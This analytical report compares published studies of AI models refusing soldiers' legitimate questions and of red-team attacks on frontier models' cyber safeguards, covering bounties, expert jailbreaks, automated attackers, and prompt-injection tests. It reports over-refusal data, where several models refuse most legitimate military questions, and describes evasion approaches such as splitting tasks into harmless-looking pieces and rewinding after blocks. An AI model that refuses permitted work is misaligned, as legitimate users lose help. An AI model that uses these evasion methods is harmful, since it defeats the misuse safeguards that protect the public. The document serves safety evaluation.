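Soldiers, like network defenders, ask about violent things for legitimate reasons. In *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models*, FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues (2026) measured how often models refuse to answer them. US Army veterans wrote 221 questions without help from AI, choosing ones that were realistic, common and likely to be refused, and the team tested 31 public models on them.

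A program searched each reply for phrases such as "I can't". If it found one, a second model decided whether the reply was a refusal, a deflection (a vague answer or a change of subject) or an admission of ignorance. Blank replies counted separately, because they probably came from an outside filter. These rows show the range:

| Model | Answered (%) | Deflected (%) | Blank (%) | Refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
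| DeepSeek-R1 | 66.7 | 6.2 | 1.4 | 25.8 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 58.1 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 41.6 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 46.6 | 6.5 | 12.8 | 33.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 38.0 | 1.2 | 0.5 | 60.3 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 16.6 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 83.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.2 | 0.6 | 0.0 | 95.2 |
| Nova 2 Lite | 1.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 98.2 |

The veterans picked questions that they expected models to refuse, so the rates don't estimate how often a soldier would meet a refusal in ordinary work. FitzGerald and colleagues work for EdgeRunner AI, a company that builds military models and has an interest in showing that general ones are inadequate. The questions remain private, although US military personnel and civil servants can ask to audit them. A vague reply that avoided the listed phrases would have counted as an answer, so the true rate of useful answers may be lower.

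Grok refused twice as often with reasoning switched on. OpenAI says reasoning helps its models apply safety policies, but a model that reasons longer may also find more reasons to refuse a legitimate user. Gemini 2.5 Pro refused 60 percent of the veterans' questions, although it was among the more compliant models on the disguised harmful requests in FORTRESS. Models may refuse a question because it uses plain military language, yet answer a well-disguised criminal request.

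Wording affects how often models refuse. When FitzGerald and colleagues had three models write 1,500 variations on the veterans' questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro refused 29.2 percent of them and GPT-5.2 refused 80.5 percent. The tested models ranked in nearly the same order by refusal rate as they had on the veterans' own questions, but they answered the machine-written ones much more often.

Training a model on military subjects evidently doesn't remove refusals the way training on harmful examples can. EdgeRunner trained gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model, for military work, and it still refused 96.7 percent of the veterans' questions, compared with 97.0 percent before. Qi and colleagues had removed most refusals from a Llama model with six steps of training on harmful examples.

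A second study, *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026), gave 21 models 519 multiple-choice questions on the law of war, rules of engagement and military ethics, and found almost no refusals. It recorded 33 in nearly 11,000 attempts, and the highest refusal rate was 1.7 percent. Some of the 33 may not have been refusals, because the study counted any reply that didn't match one of the three answer options as a refusal.

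The two results are compatible. Johns and colleagues screened their questions to avoid violence and asked models to pick the correct rule, whereas the veterans asked for the kind of help that models tend to withhold. Together, the results suggest that models readily answer quiz questions about the law of war but refuse many of the practical questions that soldiers ask. Neither study included requests from people falsely claiming to be soldiers, so neither shows how well models distinguish them from real soldiers.

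A developer could check a military customer's identity, much as it does a penetration tester's, but confirming that someone belongs to an army doesn't show that an order is lawful. A model would need to know the rules to help judge that. The best models in Johns and colleagues' test averaged 95.4 percent, so they still chose the wrong rule about once in every 22 questions, even though the correct one was among the options.

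## Adversarial testing before release: the case of Claude Fable 5

At least for Claude Fable 5, the public record of determined attacks is fuller for cybersecurity than for violence or influence campaigns. Before the model's release on 9 June 2026, Anthropic had nearly the same set of safeguards attacked by a government institute, several security firms, many bounty hunters and another AI model. The model's system card reports what each achieved, and the results at first seem to conflict. One group got past the safeguards within hours, while another had two minor successes in about 100,000 attempts.

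Anthropic expected its classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts, and it planned to update them quickly if a universal jailbreak became public. As with Claude Opus 4, Anthropic aimed to make the remaining jailbreaks slow and difficult enough that it could stop them before anyone used them at scale. Testing safeguards against that goal requires measuring how much work a jailbreak takes and how much the attacker gains from it.

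### Tasks that weaker models could do

When a model fails to write a working exploit during adversarial testing, the safeguards may have stopped it, or it may have lacked the skill. To separate these causes, Anthropic chose tasks that weaker models, roughly as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, could complete most of the time. Fable 5 is much more capable than either, so if it failed one of these tasks, it had probably refused or been blocked.

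The tasks included exploiting vulnerabilities, writing ransomware and worms (malicious programs that spread by themselves), and compromising a target system. Some needed only a few tool calls, while others needed a long interaction. Testers could do more than reword their requests. Anthropic also counts custom software that a tester builds around the model, and systems in which several models work together, as jailbreaks.

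A failed jailbreak is informative when the task is easy, but a successful one is harder to interpret. If an older model can already do the task, the jailbreak gives an attacker little new capability. Some of the tasks also had obvious legitimate uses. Anthropic mentions encrypting files on a remote server as one of the simplest. The tests are therefore better evidence of whether people could breach the safeguards than of how much damage a breach would do.

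Most of the outside testers attacked a version of Opus 4.8 with very similar safeguards, rather than Fable 5 itself. In the public bounty, for example, Anthropic used the same classifier but trained a new probe on the same data, because a probe reads a model's internal activity and has to fit that particular model. The results may not fully apply to Fable 5, since the probe may work better on one model than on the other and the two models' own refusals differ. In the Claude Code test, Opus 4.8 refused about 95 percent of plainly malicious requests and the model underlying Fable 5 refused about 90 percent, so people who attacked Opus 4.8 may have faced the stricter model.

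| Tester | Target | Effort | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Fable 5 | A few hours, then about two more days | Answers to single requests; some multi-step tool use; no reliable full tasks |
| Public bounty | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts, roughly 1,000 hours | Two task-specific jailbreaks, none universal |
| Private bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No successes |
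| Anthropic's automated tester | Fable 5 | Up to 400 turns per run | 5% of tasks completed |
| Trajectory Labs | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About five days on each of two approaches | One Firefox exploit, several simpler tasks, no universal jailbreak |
| 10a Labs | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 20 hours | No successes |
| ALICE | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Not published | Inconsistent blocking of marginal requests; no tasks completed |
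| Unnamed partner | Fable 5 | 30 public jailbreaks | 0% compliance with single harmful requests |

### Attacks in plain view

Anthropic used ExploitBench to measure how well the classifiers work when nobody is trying to evade them, which gives a baseline for judging how well they resist jailbreaks. The benchmark uses 41 recent vulnerabilities in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that repairs it, and has up to 300 turns to build an exploit. Automatic checks record which of 16 milestones it achieves, from reaching and crashing the faulty code to full control over what the program executes.

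Anthropic tested 41 vulnerabilities under two conditions, with five trials per vulnerability in each condition, for a total of 410 runs. In the first condition, the model worked until it stopped on its own. In the second, the test software prompted it to continue if it stopped early. Mythos 5, the same model with its cyber safeguards off, reached an average of 10.44 milestones in the first condition and 10.75 in the second, and it gained full control on more than half of the vulnerabilities. With Fable 5's safeguards on, the classifiers flagged 407 of the 410 runs.

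The classifiers flagged the work after an average of 27 of the 300 turns allowed. Reading a patch and compiling a program look like ordinary engineering, so the classifiers may have needed more of the work to detect its purpose. A block can't withdraw what the model has already written. The average also doesn't show how late the slowest flags came, and those would be the most useful to an attacker.

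In most of Anthropic's products, flagged work goes to Opus 4.8, which averaged 5.56 milestones with its own safeguards off. A user who triggers the classifiers therefore loses the stronger model but may still get some help from a weaker one. The classifiers missed three runs, a low rate of 0.7 percent, and Anthropic doesn't report how far the model got in them.

### Crowds competing for a reward

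A bug bounty invites outsiders to attack a system and pays those who succeed. It brings in many people, some of whom will try things that a small professional team would not think of. In an earlier bounty, Anthropic offered up to $25,000 for a verified universal jailbreak of the classifiers on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. For Fable 5, it ran two competitions with Gray Swan, a company that hosts red-teaming contests.

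In the public test, participants attacked the protected Opus 4.8 inside Claude Code. They could write their own system prompt, send several prompts in one attempt, and add tools, including other AI models. The tested model had to do all the key intellectual work. Without that rule, a participant could have used an unprotected model to write the exploit and then claimed to have jailbroken the protected one.

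Both successful jailbreaks were for simpler tasks with clear legitimate uses, and each needed wording or supporting software made for that task, so neither would have enabled an attacker to complete a whole intrusion. The public competition is therefore good evidence that a casual attacker would be unlikely to make much progress.

The test is weaker evidence about a committed attacker. A hundred thousand attempts in 1,000 hours is one every 36 seconds, so unless people ran many attempts in parallel, most attempts must have been short. Participants had no direct programming access to the model, which ruled out highly automated attacks, and they could not return to an earlier point in a conversation after being blocked. Anthropic lists both restrictions among the reasons for limited confidence in the results.

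The private competition used Fable 5 itself, but its short duration and verification requirement limited the number of submissions, and nobody succeeded. Anthropic then switched to paying testers by the hour, partly to keep them engaged with such a difficult task. Under a bounty that pays only for success, testers have the least reason to keep working on the strongest safeguards, even though those need the longest testing. A criminal hoping for a large ransom may keep going much longer.

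### An automated attacker

Anthropic's own tester was a version of Opus 4.7 trained to help with any request. In each run it tried to get the target model to finish one short task. When the target's safeguards blocked it, the tester could go back to an earlier point or start again, which let it split the task into smaller pieces. Glukhov and colleagues had argued that tasks split this way are hard to block with any filter that judges outputs one at a time.

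The tester completed 73 percent of the tasks against Opus 4.7 and 57 percent against Opus 4.8, each with its default cyber safeguards. SC Media's *‘Mythos-level’ Fable model released to public* gives more exact figures of 56.6 percent for Opus 4.8 and 5.4 percent for Fable 5, roughly a tenfold reduction. This test provides the cleanest comparison between models in the system card, because a program can apply the same method with the same persistence to every model.

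The 5 percent rate and the bounty's two successes in 100,000 attempts can both be correct, though they differ by a factor of thousands, because the first is a rate per task and the second a rate per attempt. The tester had up to 400 turns to complete each task, whereas an attempt in the bounty may have lasted less than a minute.

Anthropic doubts that the remaining 5 percent indicates a significant weakness, because some of the tasks were simple and dual-use. That is plausible, though a list of the completed tasks would have been more persuasive. The figure may also be too favourable, because Anthropic repeatedly added attacks from its internal automated testers to the classifiers' training data. If those testers resembled the one in this evaluation, the classifiers had already been trained on similar attacks, and an attacker using different methods might do better.

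### Expert teams

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, tested the launch version of Fable 5's cyber safeguards using methods it chose itself. It combined manual and automated jailbreaking with probing by cybersecurity experts. Within a few hours, its team found a jailbreak that got the model to answer single offensive cyber requests in areas such as finding and exploiting vulnerabilities.

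With about two more days of work, the team extended the approach to agentic tasks. It sometimes got the model to carry out several malicious steps in a row, but could not reliably get it to complete a long task. AISI was still modifying the attack when Anthropic released the model, and thought the changes might succeed. Because it had little time and had to adapt its methods to long tasks, AISI warned against using the hours of work to compare Fable 5 with other models. As of 26 October 2026, AISI had not posted a follow-up on these safeguards to its blog.

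Trajectory Labs, a private firm, came closer to a complete attack, though on the protected Opus 4.8 rather than Fable 5. Using custom software and repeated attempts, it got the model to exploit a vulnerability in the Firefox browser. According to the system card, the firm developed the method on an earlier version of the safeguards, then needed five days to adapt it to the launch configuration. The adapted method therefore worked against the launch safeguards, although SC Media's summary, which notes that the attack involved an earlier version, could suggest that the method was out of date by launch.

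This success matters more than its single line in the table suggests, because if the same jailbreak had worked on Fable 5, the attacker would have had a far more capable model. In Anthropic's separate Firefox evaluation, Opus 4.8 produced a working exploit in 8.8 percent of trials, compared with 88.4 percent for Mythos 5. Nobody has published whether the jailbreak would work on Fable 5, and Fable 5's different probe might have caught it. The jailbreaks that Trajectory Labs found for simpler tasks did not carry over to other tasks.

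The firm also spent about five days trying to apply Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated method that AISI announced in February 2026 as a way to produce universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. The firm got some answers to single requests and made limited progress on agentic tasks, but found no universal jailbreak. This is encouraging because the method had beaten strong defences before, but a team that did not invent it may need more than five days to use it to full effect.

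10a Labs tried a range of established techniques on one ransomware task. It reported that the classifiers responded both to risky words and to the pattern of an operation once enough of its pieces had appeared. ALICE found the classifiers inconsistent on borderline requests, as one might expect near the edge of a wide safety margin. The unnamed partner covered attack planning, exploit development and evasion of defences, and rated Fable 5's safeguards the most robust of any model it had tested.

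Anthropic reported on 30 June, after launch, that researchers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had also tested the safeguards, both as launched and as revised after a report by Amazon researchers, and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Anthropic didn't report the hours spent, the tasks or the success rates, so readers can't check CAISI's judgement or compare it with AISI's.

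### Why the results differ

Task length probably explains more of the difference than anything else. If an attacker had a 90 percent chance of getting each step past the safeguards, a 20-step task would succeed only about 12 percent of the time (0.9²⁰). AISI's results follow this pattern, with quick success on single requests, occasional success over several steps and no reliable success on whole tasks.

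The same calculation shows why it mattered that bounty participants could not rewind. If the attacker could try each step up to three times, with the same chance of success each time, a step would fail only once in a thousand times and the whole task would succeed about 98 percent of the time. Real classifiers are harder to beat, because they assess the conversation as it develops and a request that failed once will often fail again. Still, a test that ends at the first block can make safeguards look much stronger than they would be against an attacker who can go back and retry.

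Anthropic also weighted the classifiers' training data towards long agentic tasks because it sees those as the main route to widespread abuse. The classifiers' weakness on single requests is therefore partly a result of that choice. The choice is reasonable if most attackers need the model to do the work for them, but it offers less protection against a skilled attacker who needs the answer to one hard question and can do the rest alone.

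The testers' skill and the novelty of their attacks also mattered. AISI's team had invented an attack on strong defences a few months earlier. The partner that recorded 0 percent compliance used jailbreaks that were already public, which Anthropic could have trained its classifiers against. Both groups sent single requests to Fable 5's launch safeguards, so task length can't explain why only AISI found a way through. AISI most likely succeeded because it could invent and adapt attacks.

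Experts spent little time testing compared with the bounty participants, whose skill is unknown. The participants spent about 1,000 hours, while the specialist firms and AISI report efforts of hours or days. Anthropic said that the US government, AISI and other organisations spent thousands of hours red-teaming the model before launch without finding a universal jailbreak (Quartz, 2026). The tests described in the system card account for only part of that time, and it is unclear how many of the hours came from people as capable as AISI's team.

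Anthropic said in its launch announcement that outside organisations had found no universal jailbreaks "on long-form agentic tasks", and added that AISI had made progress towards one. AISI's first jailbreak worked on single requests in more than one area of offensive security, though the published findings don't give the total number of areas. It could have worked across many areas and still failed on long tasks. Anthropic's statement is accurate, but a reader who overlooks the limit to long-form agentic tasks will think that the testers found less than they did.

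### What zero successes can establish

The private bounty's zero in 2,000 looks like the strongest result in the table, and it is the easiest to overinterpret. If each submission had the same chance *p* of success and the submissions were independent, the chance of seeing no success at all would be (1 − p)²⁰⁰⁰. The largest *p* that still leaves a 5 percent chance of this is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/2000) ≈ 0.0015.

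With 95 percent confidence, the success rate would be below about 0.15 percent. Dividing 3 by the number of tries, a common shortcut, gives the same answer.

Even on these favourable assumptions, the bound allows a success rate of 0.15 percent. At that rate, an attacker would have an even chance of succeeding within about 460 tries, which would be tedious to make by hand but easy to automate.

These assumptions don't hold, because people who enter a bounty submit many variations on the same idea, and if the idea can't work, neither can its variations. Suppose the 2,000 submissions amounted to 100 distinct ideas, each of which would either always work or never work. The test would then contain only 100 independent observations, and the bound would rise from 0.15 percent to about 3 percent.

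Anthropic's tests of hidden instructions (prompt injection) show this clustering. An automated attacker made 200 attempts on Mythos 5 in each of 40 coding scenarios, and 0.45 percent of all attempts succeeded. If every attempt had been independent and equally likely to work, at least one would have succeeded in about 59 percent of the scenarios (1 − 0.9955²⁰⁰), or roughly 24 of the 40. The attacker actually succeeded in eight. Its successes were concentrated in a few weak places, which could not be identified from the thousands of failures elsewhere.

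Another of these tests shows that models equally resistant to a single attack attempt can differ by a factor of two after repeated attempts. On a set of attacks that Gray Swan had collected, one attempt had a 0.1 percent chance of success against Mythos 5, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8 alike. After 100 attempts, the chance of at least one success was 4.8 percent for Mythos 5, 6.1 percent for Mythos Preview and 9.6 percent for Opus 4.8.

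The bounty's participants were also not typical of the attackers who matter most. The bound describes an average over everyone who took part, but safeguards fail as soon as one person succeeds. If 99 of 100 participants had no chance and the last would find a jailbreak after two weeks of full-time work, a brief contest would very probably end with no successes. A determined attacker can also write software to make the attempts, build on each partial success, and choose when to stop. The private competition's rules and short duration left little room for any of this.

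Hours are a more natural measure of effort than submissions. If discoveries came at a constant rate, finding no universal jailbreak in about 1,000 hours of public testing would put that rate below about three per 1,000 hours, or one every 330 hours. Eight people working full time put in about 320 hours a week, so the result is compatible with a team of eight participants of average skill finding a universal jailbreak in about a week. It does not directly measure how long a better team would need. Anthropic had hoped for several days of resistance to top experts, and the published tests support that hope for long tasks but were too short to support a claim of months.

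The bound from the partner's 0 percent is even looser. Anthropic doesn't state how many requests the partner sent. If the 30 jailbreaks were a random sample of all public ones, zero successes would still be consistent with up to 9.5 percent of public jailbreaks working. A positive result doesn't require this calculation. AISI's one jailbreak proved that single-request jailbreaks existed, regardless of how often other testers failed.

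### Classifiers and trained refusals

A harmful answer reaches the user only if the classifiers let it through and the model agrees to give it, so every successful attempt in these tests got past both layers. A failed attempt is less informative because either layer may have stopped it, and Anthropic doesn't break down the failures by layer.

ExploitBench most clearly separates the effects of safety training from those of the classifiers. Without the classifiers, the model built complete exploits for more than half of the vulnerabilities, so its safety training did little or nothing to prevent that work. The classifiers flagged almost every run. The training's weak effect is less of a failure than it seems, because Anthropic offers the same model, as Mythos 5, to defenders who need to develop exploits. Training the model to refuse such work would almost certainly make it less useful to them,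 so Anthropic relied on the classifiers to stop everyone else.

The automated tester's results support the same conclusion. It completed most of its tasks on Opus 4.6, which has no classifiers that block cyber requests and so relies mainly on its own refusals. Those trained refusals evidently failed under 400 turns of persistent effort. For Fable 5, the obvious control would be to run the same tester on Mythos 5 without classifiers, but Anthropic published no such result. Mythos 5 refused fewer malicious requests than Opus 4.8 in the Claude Code test, so better refusals are unlikely to explain the drop from 57 to 5 percent. The classifiers probably account for nearly all of it.

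Etay Maor, a vice president at the security company Cato Networks, told SC Media that the capabilities remain in the model and that the protections on top are "speed bumps rather than barricades". The test results largely support this, and his description is close to Anthropic's stated aim of making attacks slow and costly. The protections' usefulness depends on how much time and effort it takes to get past them. At launch, AISI could not achieve a complete agentic attack on Fable 5 in its first few days of testing.

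The tests also revealed different gaps. Plain malicious requests in Claude Code had already exposed the limits of safety training. AISI's early success exposed a gap in how the whole system handled single requests. Trajectory Labs showed that several days of work on one task could defeat the safeguards for that task, and ALICE found that the safety margin was uneven. The published results do not show whether Anthropic's monitoring would have noticed the testers, although the company's case for its safeguards depends on catching attackers while they search for weaknesses.

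After launch, an independent study, *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026), tested the combined system again. It used an uncensored open-weight model to attack several Claude models with automated jailbreak methods, with no human expert involved. Five AI judges from different developers reviewed each apparent success, and at least four had to agree that the reply was harmful. With the two methods run in full on every model, cybersecurity requests succeeded in 0.28 percent of attempts on Fable 5 (four of about 1,450) and 9.24 percent on Opus 4.8 (134 of about 1,450). No requests to develop exploits succeeded on Fable 5.

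This supports Anthropic's claim that Fable 5 is much harder to misuse than Opus 4.8, but does not establish why. Across all ten subjects in the study, Fable 5 replied to 56 percent of the attempts and Opus 4.8 to 91 percent. With the stronger of the two methods, 5.0 percent of all attempts succeeded against Fable 5 and 8.5 percent against Opus 4.8. When Franco counted only the attempts that got a reply, the rates were almost the same, at 9.7 and 10.1 percent. A model that replies less often will score better on such a test even if it is just as easy to mislead when it does reply.

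The same could be true of the cybersecurity figures. If Fable 5 replied to only 39 of the 1,450 attempts, or 2.7 percent, the four successful attempts would mean it was as easy to break as Opus 4.8 when it did reply. A reply rate that low is conceivable, because the classifiers flagged over 99 percent of the ExploitBench runs. Which layer withheld the answer makes little difference to someone worried about attacks, but it matters a great deal for judging whether safety training has improved, because the trained refusals behind the classifiers may be no stronger than the older model's.

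## Comparing safeguards across models and over time

AISI needed a few hours to get Fable 5 to answer single offensive cyber requests. Whether that is a good result depends on how long similar attacks take to succeed against other models. The published figures for those models come from several teams with different tasks and kinds of access.

### Expert hours as a measure

The best-known measure is the time that expert red-teamers need to find a universal jailbreak. It has an advantage over refusal rates, which depend on who chose the prompts, because an attacker has to spend skilled hours on any model. A developer that lengthens the attack from ten minutes to ten days has put it beyond most casual users.

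The result also depends on the experts, though. A team that has attacked a developer's earlier products starts with methods that nearly worked last time. Public knowledge can matter even more, because the time needed to bypass unchanged safeguards falls sharply once somebody posts a working jailbreak.

Access also affects how long it takes to find a jailbreak. OpenAI told its outside testers on GPT-6 Astra which stage of the safeguards had blocked a request, and many of its own red-teamers could read the model's private reasoning and the company's internal safeguard policies. Ordinary users get none of this information, so they would probably need longer to find the same jailbreak, and they risk losing their accounts while they look.

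Automation makes it harder to measure the effort behind an attack in hours, because there is no sensible way to convert computing time into expert time. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes four AISI experts asking a chatbot how to make anthrax. When it declined, they used a custom algorithm to send it thousands of questions and prompts until it gave them a recipe. One measured part of OpenAI's automated red-teaming of Astra took an estimated 200,000 GPU-hours, or about 23 years on a single GPU, counting only the computing time for the model under attack.

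### A 40-fold rise in biology

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* summarised two years of testing in December 2025. AISI had found a universal jailbreak for every system whose safeguards it tested. These jailbreaks reliably produced forbidden answers that were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards. They therefore avoided most of the loss of quality that Cunningham and colleagues measured when they jailbroke Claude Opus 4.

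The report's most quoted comparison involves two unnamed models released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for the first and more than seven hours for the second. Both tests concerned biological misuse. The UK government's accompanying press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, called this a roughly 40-fold improvement without mentioning biology, so a reader could easily take it as a figure for safeguards in general.

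Progress in safeguards against biological misuse should not be assumed to extend to cybersecurity. AISI found much more limited progress outside biology, and in one comparison, experts needed far less time to jailbreak the same model for other kinds of misuse than for biological misuse. Some forbidden requests needed no jailbreak. AISI suggests that safeguards are easier to build for subjects with fewer harmless uses.

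Even within biology, one pair of tests is weak evidence of how large the improvement was. If jailbreaks turn up at a constant average rate in each test, two equally strong systems would produce a ratio of *r* or higher, in a given direction, with probability 1/(1 + *r*). For a ratio of 42, that is 1/43, or about 2.3 percent, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But the same assumption gives a 95 percent confidence interval of about 1.1 to 1,600 for the true ratio. AISI also presented the pair as an example, and a striking example from a larger collection is weaker evidence than a pair chosen in advance.

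How the two jailbreaks worked is more informative than the ratio. The first used a publicly known vulnerability, while the second required the expert to develop a new attack. The 10 minutes for the first therefore partly measured how much useful material was already on the internet. Defending against known attacks is still a real improvement, because it protects against the many people who can copy a jailbreak but couldn't invent one.

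More capable models did not necessarily have stronger safeguards. AISI used results from a public competition to compare models' scores on a difficult science test with how often attacks on them succeeded. Capability accounted for only about 10 percent of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). AISI attributes the differences mostly to how much effort each company put into its defences. A more capable model may be easier to attack if it can interpret a language or encoding that the classifier guarding it cannot.

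### Six hours for hacking advice

The closest public counterpart for cybersecurity is a New York Times report that AISI's red team broke through the safeguards on OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model in spring 2026 and got hacking tips from it in about six hours. The article doesn't name the model, but it was probably GPT-5.5, whose cyber capabilities AISI had evaluated shortly before.

The closeness of six hours to the seven in the biology test means very little, because "hacking tips" could be anything from general advice to a working exploit, and the article doesn't specify whether the method worked across many tasks or over long agentic ones. AISI's caution about comparing its Fable 5 times with those for other models applies here too. Still, this result and the one for Fable 5 suggest that in the first half of 2026, a very skilled team could get some offensive cyber help from a leading model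 of either company within about a working day.

Evidence on Google's and xAI's models is less precise. The New York Times includes Gemini among the models in which AISI found major safety gaps, but doesn't report how many hours it took to get past Gemini's safeguards. The US Government Accountability Office tested Gemini and xAI's Grok but didn't identify each company's results. Neither source shows how long a Google or xAI model would withstand an expert who wanted a working exploit.

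### Tests of newer models

Anthropic and OpenAI have since published outside tests of three newer models. In the Claude tests, the testers had to get the model to complete specific offensive tasks.

| Model | Tester | Effort | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) | Trajectory Labs | About 100 hours | One task completed; no new universal jailbreak |
| Claude Opus 5 | 10a Labs | About 16 hours, plus an automated attacker | No tasks completed |
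| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan | 150 automated attempts per task | No tasks completed |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) | Trajectory Labs | About 74 hours, over 6,500 requests | No complete exploit from Fable 5.1 alone; no universal jailbreak |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | Four private firms | Hours not stated | No jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria |

Trajectory Labs tested both models, which removes differences between testers as a source of variation. It completed one task on Opus 5 and none on Fable 5.1, but this is poor evidence that Fable 5.1 is harder to jailbreak. If the firm had kept succeeding at a rate of one task per 100 hours, it would still have had about a 48 percent chance (e^−0.74) of completing no tasks in 74 hours. Its success on Opus 5 also relied on prompting specific to that task, which Anthropic doesn't expect to work readily on others.

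The details of the Fable 5.1 test are more revealing than its result of zero. Trajectory Labs reported 11 possible breaks across four tasks, and Anthropic reviewed the transcripts. In one, the model had found and patched the vulnerability, which Anthropic's policy allows. In the other ten, the testers had split the task into requests that were each defensive or educational, such as asking for a fix and a test to verify it, and the policy allowed those too.

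Glukhov and colleagues described this problem of combined outputs. The testers did not get a working exploit this way from Fable 5.1 alone, but a skilled attacker could still save time by using such pieces and writing the rest, or asking another model to write it. Whether the ten cases count as safeguard failures depends partly on policy, and a company that permits more will tend to record fewer jailbreaks.

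OpenAI uses a different standard. It first checks whether a jailbreak gets the model to do more of what policy forbids, then uses ExploitBench to measure how much of the model's ability remains. The four firms found no jailbreak that met this standard. A method that produced one useful piece of hacking advice might not have met it, so their result doesn't show that Astra would have resisted AISI for longer than six hours.

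OpenAI's internal team found new jailbreaks that got Astra to help with exploit development, and the company added mitigations for them. The team had better access than the outside firms, which may be why it succeeded and they didn't. An attacker without that access would have a harder time finding such weaknesses.

### Which layer improved

OpenAI's recent models show how a developer can strengthen one layer of safeguards while another stays the same. On the company's cyber jailbreak set, which tests the model without production safeguards, GPT-5.5 refused 57 percent of prompts and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 percent, a difference well within the margin of error. Judged by this test alone, OpenAI made no progress between the two models.

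For GPT-5.6, OpenAI worked mainly on the system around the model. It added classifiers that read the model's internal activity, and it improved coverage of universal jailbreaks that its automated attackers had found. When one of these classifiers detects signs of a harmful answer, the system pauses the output while a second check examines the content, then blocks the answer or lets it continue. The big improvement in trained refusals came later, with Astra.

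For Astra, OpenAI also gave its monitors more context on high-risk users, including their activity across conversations. This could help against attackers who split a task across several sessions, which neither the refusal test nor a single-conversation classifier is designed to catch. Astra's score of 91.5 percent on the jailbreak set would not reflect any improvement from this change.

Anthropic's changes over the summer were mostly to what it allows. It began allowing searches for flaws in source code but not in compiled programs, where it considers such searches more typical of attackers. In its automated test, Fable 5.1 was about as robust as Fable 5, and the company says Fable 5.2 matches Fable 5.1.

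Risk can rise even when safeguards stay equally robust, because the model behind them keeps getting stronger, which makes a jailbreak somewhat more useful to whoever finds it. With safeguards off, the model underlying Fable 5.1 wrote working Firefox exploits in 98 percent of trials, compared with 88.4 percent for the one underlying Fable 5. It also achieved the most serious grade of exploit on 17 open-source targets, up from 13.

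Safeguards that refuse more harmful requests can also refuse more harmless ones. In a biological test by SecureBio, Astra with its safeguards refused 82.9 percent of the requests it was supposed to refuse, compared with 66.2 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. But it also refused 4.7 percent of harmless requests, compared with 1 percent for Sol. A comparison of cyber safeguards therefore needs both rates. SecureBio's later work on GPT-6.2 Astra was also about biology, so it can't supply the missing cyber figure.

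### Open-weight models and the lag

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can cheaply remove its trained refusals and run it without classifiers. The developer can't fix copies already downloaded. AISI's attacks on such models accordingly took very little time, though its attacks on some closed models with weak safeguards took no longer.

One possible defence is to keep dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model has less harmful knowledge to withhold. In October 2026, AISI reported that this worked well and selectively in open-weight protein models, but that further training might undo it. The approach looks harder to apply to hacking, because a model that can repair a memory flaw already knows much of what it needs to exploit one.

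The capabilities of open-weight models therefore matter more than their refusals. In July 2026, AISI found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The lag had been six to ten months through most of 2025. That same month, AISI and its US counterpart, CAISI, jointly tested the cyber capability of the Chinese model Kimi K3, but not its safeguards, and found that it trailed the leading closed American models. CAISI judged Fable 5's safeguards favourably but gave no figures to compare with other models.

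The lag limits how long even perfect safeguards can withhold an ability. Let *J* be the time from a closed model's release until attackers have a good enough jailbreak, and *L* the time until an unrestricted model can do the same work. The safeguards then keep that ability from attackers for at most

min(J, L).

If *L* is five months, raising *J* from two weeks to two months gives defenders about six more weeks, but raising it from one year to two gives them no extra time, because attackers will have switched to the open-weight model long before then. *J* is measured in calendar time, so it depends on how many people are trying as well as how many hours each of them needs.

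Safeguards matter for tasks that only the strongest models can do, because a jailbreak adds less capability when other models can do the same task. After researchers got Fable 5 to demonstrate an exploit in June 2026, Anthropic found that every other model it tested could produce the same demonstration, including the open-weight Kimi K2.7, so safeguards on Fable 5 could not have kept that exploit from anyone.

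The safeguards are still useful. Developers usually release a stronger model before open-weight models match the previous one, so there is nearly always some ability that only closed models have. AISI calls the delay before that ability becomes cheap and widespread an "adaptation buffer", which gives defenders time to prepare. In cybersecurity, they can use the stronger model to find and fix flaws. They need access to do this, so a developer that blocks defenders as well as attackers wastes much of the time it has gained.

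The lag of four to seven months is estimated from test scores, and it may be longer for real attacks because an intrusion is a long task. When AISI compared the general ability of open and closed models in 2025, it estimated a lag of four months from a collection of popular benchmarks and up to eight months from tests of how long a task the models could complete. It suggested that developers of open models may tune them for the popular benchmarks, or that these models do worse on long tasks. But an attacker doesn't need an open-weight model if a closed one of similar ability has weak safeguards, and *L* could then be much shorter than AISI's figures.

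### What weakens the comparisons

A company's results may not be comparable even with its own earlier ones if it has changed the test. For the Fable 5.1 system card, Anthropic changed the test that uses its automated attacker. It removed two tasks that no longer worked, added seven, switched to a newer model for catching false successes, and ran the test eight times per model. It then repeated the test on Fable 5 and two other models, so the new scores can be compared with one another. However, any difference between a Fable 5.1 score and Fable 5's launch score of about 5 percent would reflect changes to both the model and the test.

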